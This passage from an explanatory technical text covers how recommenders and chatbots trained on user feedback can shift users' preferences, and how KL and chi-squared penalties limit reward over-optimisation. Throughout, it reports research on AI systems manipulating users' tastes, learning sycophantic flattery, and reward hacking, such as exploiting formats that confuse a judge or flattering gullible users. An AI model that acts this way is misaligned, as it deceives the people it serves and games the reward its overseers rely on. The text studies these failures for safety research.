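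Ordinary short-horizon agents almost always defected, but with population-based training and a large population they often cooperated. More surprisingly, Q-learning agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no weight on future rewards and no selection. An agent that usually repeats its last action will mostly cooperate in rounds that follow cooperation, and those rounds give higher rewards whatever it does. Cooperation can then look as rewarding as defection. Setting the horizon to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will defect, so a developer has to test how the system behaves.

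Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made a simulated news recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also shifted users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. They had built drift into the simulated users, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. They also tried moving each recommender to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from changing users would go to another recommender. This mostly solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news recommender.

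### Forecasting the change before release

If neither a short nor a long horizon is safe, a developer needs to know how a particular recommender will affect its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting this from existing logs before release.

They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a hidden list of numbers, $u_t$. An item $x$ is a list of the same length, and its value to the user is $u_t^{\top} x$. Suppose the man from the introduction, whose video app got him interested in fishing, starts with preferences of 0.8 for cookery and 0.2 for fishing. A cookery video is then worth 0.8 to him and a fishing video 0.2. By spring his preferences, and so the values of the two videos, have changed to 0.3 and 0.9.

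Logs contain choices but not preferences, so the method needs an assumption about how one leads to the other. If the app shows a selection of items $s_t$, the user picks item $x$ with probability

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, u_t^{\top} x}$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the selection and β is how consistently he picks what he values. At the start, with equal numbers of cookery and fishing videos, he picks cookery 65% of the time if β is 1 and 92% of the time if β is 4. Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender gains by moving people towards preferences on which they act consistently. It can also gain by moving them towards subjects on which there is more to show.

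A neural network then learns from the logs how preferences change. Given a user's history, it outputs a probability for each possible $u_{t+1}$. The choice formula turns these probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick next. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the actual picks, so users never have to state their preferences.

To test a new recommender, the developer starts from a real user's history. The network estimates the user's current preferences, the new recommender chooses a selection, and the software uses the choice formula to draw a simulated pick. It then adds that pick to the history and repeats the process. Many such runs give a forecast of how the user's preferences would change. The forecast will be reliable only if the network can handle histories unlike those in its training data, which is more likely if the logs come from several different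 recommenders.

The forecast doesn't say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead name a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change at all, which keeps the initial preferences $u_0$. The other is the change they would expect under a recommender that picks items at random. It stands in for "natural" change, since a random recommender cannot pursue any aim of its own. The distance between the actual preferences under a recommender π and a safe path is

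$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\Big]$$

which is how much more the user values what he picks than he would have valued it with the safe preferences. When the new angler watches a fishing video, it adds 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, if his initial preferences are the safe ones. This is not a distance in the usual sense, because it can be negative. A cookery video at the same moment adds 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5, so a mixed diet can partly hide how far his tastes have moved.

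Subtracting a multiple of each distance from engagement and rescaling gives the penalised objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\,(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_0 + \nu_2\,(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}}\Big]$$

where $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ are the preferences expected under the random recommender, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalties. Each item counts three times, for the user as he is, as he was and as he would have become. If his preferences under a random recommender would have been 0.7 and 0.3, and both weights are 1, a fishing video scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 and a cookery video scores 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.8. The recommender would do better if he watched cookery, although he now much prefers fishing.

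### What the penalty costs

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because real preferences cannot be observed directly. The users followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are more convenient to hold. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from manipulating users. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on these users, when the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed and set both penalty weights to 1.

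| Score | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove nearly all users to the same preferences, and the items they ended up choosing had negative value by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender had the same kind of effect, but weaker. Adding the penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised its score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

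The loss of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, is 30%, and it leaves engagement below that of the short-horizon recommender without a penalty. A company that sells advertising would not consider this slight. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher sum shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of what is good for users.

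When the team replaced full knowledge with a network trained on logs, penalised long-horizon training still gave a sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The network overestimated the manipulative recommender's sum, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly. A developer could therefore use such a forecast to choose between recommenders, but should not rely on it to decide whether one is safe enough to release.

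Both definitions of a safe shift are also debatable. The penalty still applies when a recommender introduces someone to jazz and he remains grateful for it. A random feed also influences people, and few would call that influence natural. Carroll and colleagues' ideal was the change a user would undergo if he could see and consider everything available, but nobody can measure that.

### Removing the incentive

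The penalty gives a recommender a reason to keep users' tastes as they were, because users who keep their old tastes pick items that score well by those tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim for a system with no reason to move tastes in either direction. Their method is for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what outcome would be good and easy to do harm on purpose.

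Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is how the delicate part develops after the action. A path-specific objective scores it by $U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$, where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is how that part would have developed after a default action $\bar{a}$. The system therefore gets credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In the news app, the calculation could hold the reader's tastes at their present values. It would then assume that she clicks 20% of trial stories however many she has seen, so 30 trial stories would score 6 and the varied mix would score 12.

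Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this kind of objective could respond to a new interest without having had an incentive to create it.

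They then tested the method in a version of the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues. The default was either the users' initial preferences, the preferences expected under random recommendations, or a simple rule for how preferences develop. All three reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because these users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly showed users the same subjects. Moving recommenders between environments, as Krueger's team had tried, slowed the drift at first but later increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

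The method therefore removes the incentive to influence users, but the system can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable in this sense, since people hear arguments from many sides. The method would fail if, for example, the material a user finds most interesting also happened to radicalise him.

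A developer also can't confirm the calculation by experiment. Beyond a single step, no A/B test can measure what would have happened if a recommendation had affected clicks but not tastes, because no real user can be in that situation. The developer has to rely on a model of the user and on assumptions about how its parts interact.

### When the reward function itself changes

Penalties and path-specific objectives both require someone to choose a baseline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any choice would work in general. They extend the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to include the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action becomes $R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so the same action in the same situation can be good under one θ and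 bad under another. The system's actions can also change θ.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first showing has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at +100. The total reward is zero after two showings and positive from the third onwards. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would want the system never to show him such material, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to do so.

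Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so one step of manipulation can be enough |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old views, or make the person miserable |
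| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives no credit for improvement beyond natural change, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of θ unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Misses later costs and limits what the system can do |
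| Privileged reward | One state of mind that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still favour harmful influence |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Using the initial judgement can still lead to harmful influence, although it seems the safest answer for Bob. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. Maximising reward by his initial judgement means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would then rate every day at −10. The natural-shifts answer has the same problem, because Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet without interference.

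Myopic reward also fails because a system with a one-step horizon will always choose clickbait, which raises a user's engagement today but lowers his trust later. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Yet Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always favour influencing a user if the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run. Lengthening the horizon therefore reduces some kinds of harmful influence and encourages others.

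The last notion in the table, ParetoUD, requires a policy π to satisfy

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \ge EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_{\theta}$ is the expected total reward as judged from state of mind θ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that cannot be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. But the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories at all, so the system can only do nothing. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the less a system can do for them.

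Many existing methods resemble one of these notions. Long-horizon recommenders maximise something close to real-time reward. Annotators judge a chatbot's reply after reading it, so training on their ratings is closest to final reward, which may help to explain sycophancy. The hindsight ratings proposed by Liang and colleagues are also closest to final reward. Their method stops a chatbot from gaining reward by making false claims about a television, but it would not stop the chatbot from gaining reward by changing what the shopper wants from one.

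The examples are tiny, and each shows only that a notion can fail, not that it often does. Even without a theory, people manage to help friends whose wishes change, and Carroll and colleagues think AI systems may be able to make similarly acceptable compromises. But better data seems unlikely to solve the problem, because the analysis already assumes that the developer knows every version of the person's preferences.

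### Evidence from real users

All the drift described so far occurred in simulated users, and in most cases the researchers wrote the rule that produced it. These experiments can show what a recommender would learn if people reacted in a certain way, but not whether people actually react that way.

Field experiments show that the ranking of a feed can change people's attitudes. In the clearest case, an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on made users' political opinions more conservative on several current issues. Switching it off had no comparable effect, perhaps partly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. If so, some of a recommender's influence may outlast its use. Experiments by Piccardi's and Stray's teams also slightly changed how warmly people felt towards the other party.

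Those two teams chose their rankings to study attitudes, and Gauthier's experiment compared two existing feeds. None of the three experiments tested whether a recommender had learned to change people because the changed users were easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and these later experiments did not measure it. Political attitudes are also only one kind of preference, and they may be harder to change than a taste in videos.

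A direct test of user tampering would randomly assign people to recommenders that differ only in their horizon. Researchers would measure people's tastes before and after, preferably by letting them choose from an unranked list outside the app, since choices within the app depend on what it offers. If the long-horizon group's tastes changed more, and the change accounted for its extra engagement, that would be good evidence of tampering. The test would be hard to justify ethically if the researchers expected harm, but easier to justify if a platform already used both kinds of recommender.

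### Who may decide which changes are acceptable

No measurement can settle whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's case, with identical rewards, could also describe a system that encouraged him to exercise, which he hated at first and later came to value. Many people would approve of that influence. The formulas contain no criterion for which influence is legitimate, so somebody has to supply one.

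The user is the obvious person to ask, but the answer may depend on when they are asked. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would make her first request pointless. Her answer afterwards may be even less reliable, because the assistant could have produced her approval by spending months soothing her worries about her health.

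Consent in advance is strongest when the person has asked for a specific change, such as by signing up for a language course or for help with giving up smoking. The developer can then judge the system's influence against a stated aim, and the user can stop. Few people have asked a video app to change their tastes, so its developer can't appeal to consent in the same way. Developers could at least ask users which changes they would welcome, though Carroll and colleagues note that their framework has no direct way to express such wishes.

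In practice, the developer usually decides, by choosing the horizon, the baseline and the weight of any penalty. The developer also has a financial interest in the answer, because the changes that make users easier to satisfy are often the ones that bring in money. Publishing those choices, along with measurements of how users' preferences change, would allow outsiders to challenge them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be unethical to write down any ranking of political opinions for a system to pursue. That is a good argument for removing the system's incentive to influence such opinions, even though some influence will remain. The argument is weaker for a therapy chatbot, because its users come to it to change.

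## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

A developer who cannot say which changes in users are good can still limit how far the system itself moves, usually with a KL penalty on the policy's distance from the reference model. Unlike the penalty on preference shifts, which needed an estimate of users' tastes, this penalty needs only the output probabilities of the two models, which the developer can calculate.

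### Why high scores select for error

The proxy reward of a reply is the sum of its true benefit $v$ and an error $e$:

$$\hat{r} = v + e$$

The error in a reply's score may come from a reward model that learned from too little data, or from users who reward the wrong thing. A reply can score highly because it has a large benefit or because its score has a large positive error, so a developer who selects for high scores gets some replies of both kinds.

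Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the shares for a simple case. If $v$ and $e$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a reply with score $\hat{r}$ has an expected benefit of

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat{r}] = \hat{r}\; \frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose that benefit and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and that a chatbot writes 16 replies and sends the one with the highest score. That score will be about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is benefit and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 replies to choose from, the top score is about 4.6 and the benefit 2.3. The benefit is only half the score in both cases, but choosing from more replies still improves the reply that is sent.

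In real training, the benefit often rises and then falls, which independent noise can't fully explain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may score every longer answer higher, including answers far longer than anyone wants to read. The error then grows as the policy moves away from the replies in the training data.

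Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does score higher on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what the developer wanted.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting the curve requires a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its choices between pairs of replies to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

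They measured the distance from the starting model by the KL divergence. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

in units called nats. It is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability. A policy that always gives a reply that the reference gave 10% of the time is at a distance of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

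With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The first formula is for choosing the best of $n$ replies by proxy score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two and depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks. Under the second, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, and beyond that point the developer would have done better not to train. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

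Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The curve later appeared in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the fall and may have made it worse.

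Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Allowing more than about $\ln M$ nats gains nothing in this model, and in practice it risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore double the useful divergence, from about 7 nats to 14, and raise the best gain by only 41%.

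To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained small proxy models on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the results show that the gain grows very slowly but don't determine which formula is right. The experiments used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that the developer chose all the comparisons in advance. On-policy feedback breaks that assumption and could be worth more per comparison.

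In both studies, the gold model is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real labels can also differ from what people want. That difference may be the larger problem with user feedback. If users prefer flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly has no error by this measure.

### The penalty and its solution

With a KL penalty of strength β, training looks for the policy that maximises

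$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is the reweighting rule that has already appeared in connection with edits and sycophancy:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

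$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem. The reference model gives a flattering reply with probability 0.1 and a candid one with probability 0.9. The candid reply is better for her, but the reward model gives the flattering reply a score of 1 and the candid reply a score of 0.

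| Penalty strength β | Flattering reply's weight multiplied by | Its new probability | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |

A strong penalty keeps the chatbot mostly candid, and a weak one barely slows the change. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every score by four has the same effect as dividing β by four. The penalty also ignores which reply is better. If the reference had given an excellent answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90%, the same β would have limited the shift towards the excellent answer just as much.

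Developers cannot list every possible reply, so they approximate this solution. The policy writes a reply, and the training software subtracts a penalty from the reply's score. The penalty is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that the trained policy can never produce a reply that has zero probability under the reference. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long text can be extremely small.

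The penalty may only slow training down. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. Increasing the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. In a textbook, Lambert takes the more favourable view that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

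Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some recent projects train without a KL penalty on tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. They add that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge. User feedback normally reaches the policy through a learned reward.

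### What happens when the reference moves

The reference is most often the model before reinforcement learning, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round. With continual updates, the version now in use is a natural choice, but the reference then moves with each update, so the penalty can fail to limit total drift.

After one round, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the new reference and the reward stays the same, the next round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds,

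$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would have produced with a penalty of β/$k$. In the poem example with β at 1, the flattering reply's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86. Four rounds at β = 1 equal one round at β = 0.25, and ten equal one at 0.1. At Composer's rate of one update every five hours, ten rounds would take about two days.

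None of the four rounds moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from the previous version, but by the end it is 1.58 nats from the original. A developer who checks only the latest step would see nothing unusual.

The reward model usually also changes between rounds. The exponents then add up, so the final policy depends on the sum of the rewards from all rounds. Errors that vary between rounds partly cancel in that sum, while an error shared by all rounds grows in proportion to their number. Fresh feedback can therefore correct a reward model's accidental mistakes, but any bias the users themselves have would keep accumulating in the policy.

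Gao and colleagues expected fresh feedback to help. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and a new reward model with the same constants guides each one, their second formula gives a final gold score that is higher by

$$b\, d \ln k$$

This result assumes that the distances add up. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens over four rounds. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they collected comparisons of the current policy's replies, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. They varied where the policy started.

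Starting every round from the original model, with a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances, though most of the improvement had come by the third. When each round started from the previous round's policy instead, the divergence accumulated. The policy over-optimised in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending the previous policy's weights with those of its own starting point gave steady improvement, but could not recover the worst runs.

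This is the closest available test of drift under repeated updates, and its results favour restarting the policy in each round. But the models were tiny, there were only four rounds, and no real users took part. Restarting also means that the policy has to relearn everything each time, and training a reward model on all past data takes longer with every round.

Moving the reference can be justified. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies long training runs on reasoning tasks, found that the KL term gradually came to dominate the training objective, so the policy almost stopped changing. The paper's solution is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy from time to time. This lets the policy move further from the original model, which is the aim when the reward is reliable.

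Ackermann and colleagues found that such resets also helped with a learned reward model, on a task of summarising online posts. They explain that a hack often depends on a precise trick, such as a format that confuses the judge, so a small change in the output loses most of the score. Resets led the policy towards flatter peaks in the reward, where the reward model was more accurate. The team then penalised steepness by subtracting the squared size of the reward's gradient, and got better results than with a KL penalty. They do not claim that this protects against a peak that is both flat and wrong. Flattery may well produce such a peak, since a user who enjoys praise will probably enjoy it in many wordings.

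A developer who updates the reference model can keep the original and record the distance from it after every round. This lets the developer see the 1.58 nats of drift but does not stop it.

### When a small distance allows a large change

Even with a fixed reference, the penalty works only if it is large for harmful changes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that it can be close to zero for such changes when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

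Their proof uses a policy that behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose a developer's policy produces outputs scoring above a threshold $t$ with probability $10/t$. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. The table compares the penalty when the reference model's probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-t}$.

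| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in score with arbitrarily little divergence by making the extreme outputs rarer and more extreme. If these extreme scores are due to error, users don't benefit from them. No value of β prevents this, because $Z$ in the solution is infinite for every β.

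Current reward models do not seem to pose this danger. Kwa and colleagues had one open reward model score 16,000 replies from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for so much divergence. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

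The probability of a heart cannot exceed 1, so a score like Meta's P[Love] has no tail to exploit. Total viewing time and share counts have no such limit. A developer can cap them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can be a mistake where real value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

Light-tailed error is not enough to ensure that relaxing the penalty helps, either. If the error is also independent of the benefit, and the benefit has no ceiling, relaxing the penalty makes the benefit grow without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw the benefit fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and benefit were connected, so that replies with large errors also tended to be bad. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can do harm. If a reward model judges excellent and terrible replies exactly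 but is erratic about ordinary ones, the highest scores will go to ordinary replies that it overrates, and selecting more strongly for high scores will stop helping.

A more common problem is that the penalty is weak against harmful outputs that are already likely under the reference model. If the model switches entirely to a reply with reference probability $p$, the penalty is at most β ln(1/$p$). This limit is 27.6β for a string of gibberish with a probability of one in a trillion, 2.3β for the flattering reply, and only 1.2β for a reply that the reference model already gives 30% of the time. The penalty is therefore strongest against nonsense, which users would reject anyway.

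Meta's chatbot, for example, said goodbye more often when trained with the larger weight on hearts. If its reference model said goodbye as often as the version trained without hearts, that increase required a divergence of only about 0.02 nats per reply. A KL penalty would have to be very strong to discourage such a small change.

The average divergence can also be small when behaviour changes greatly for a few users. Suppose that a chatbot switches from 10% flattery to constant flattery for the 2% of users who reward it most, and treats everyone else as before. The divergence is 2.3 nats for those users and 0.046 on average. If the change were spread evenly over all users, the same average divergence would raise flattery only from 10% to about 20%. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small but targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

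The penalty does not protect the minority in training either. The solution applies to each prompt separately, so what the chatbot learns to do for a gullible user depends on the rewards in that user's conversations, regardless of how satisfied other users are. A limit on the average divergence may be worse, since the policy can concentrate all of its divergence on the prompts where that increases reward the most. Measuring divergence separately for different kinds of user would reveal more, if the developer knows which kinds to separate.

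### Stronger penalties

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

A model that always gives a reply with a reference probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8 under KL divergence and 999,999 under chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared penalty is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and ten million at the higher one, so the penalty for rarer and more extreme outputs is no longer small.

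The improvement is much smaller for outputs that were already common. In the poem example, constant flattery has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the reference and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Moving the reference is also still a problem. With a chi-squared penalty of strength 1, one round raises the flattering reply's probability from 0.10 to 0.145, but four rounds raise it to 0.39 if the reference is reset between rounds.

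In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when training uses a fixed set of comparisons. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of DPO, and prove that the resulting policy competes well with any policy whose replies the data cover adequately, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

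Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a definition. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive across the reference policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. From this they derive a guarantee. If $G$ is the improvement in true reward and $\hat{G}$ the improvement in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference, then

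$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat{G} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy had risen by only 0.6 standard deviations, the guaranteed gain would be zero. The developer needs a fair estimate of the correlation, which is hard to get when nobody can measure the true reward. The guarantee does not apply to the poem example, where the correlation is negative because the better reply has the lower score.

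The divergence in this guarantee covers both the situations a policy reaches and its choices in each one. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the situations reached captures that drift directly. The developer cannot calculate this penalty exactly, so training estimates it from the output of a second network that learns to tell the two policies' situations apart.

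The team compared penalties in five simulated tasks. The figures below are true rewards, where higher is better. Each is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on outputs | Chi-squared on outputs | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
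| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as outputs |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, penalising differences from the reference policy's outputs prevented this but improved little or not at all on that policy. Also penalising differences in the situations visited brought real gains. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty scored 0.13 higher than the KL penalty, less than the variation between the KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, so a developer without it would probably get somewhat worse results.

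The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because it visits no further situations. They differ in long conversations and for agents such as Composer that take many steps. A recommender can also gradually change its users' state of mind, and a penalty on visited situations would register the change if the developer included state of mind in the description of a situation.

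### Several reward models, or an early stop

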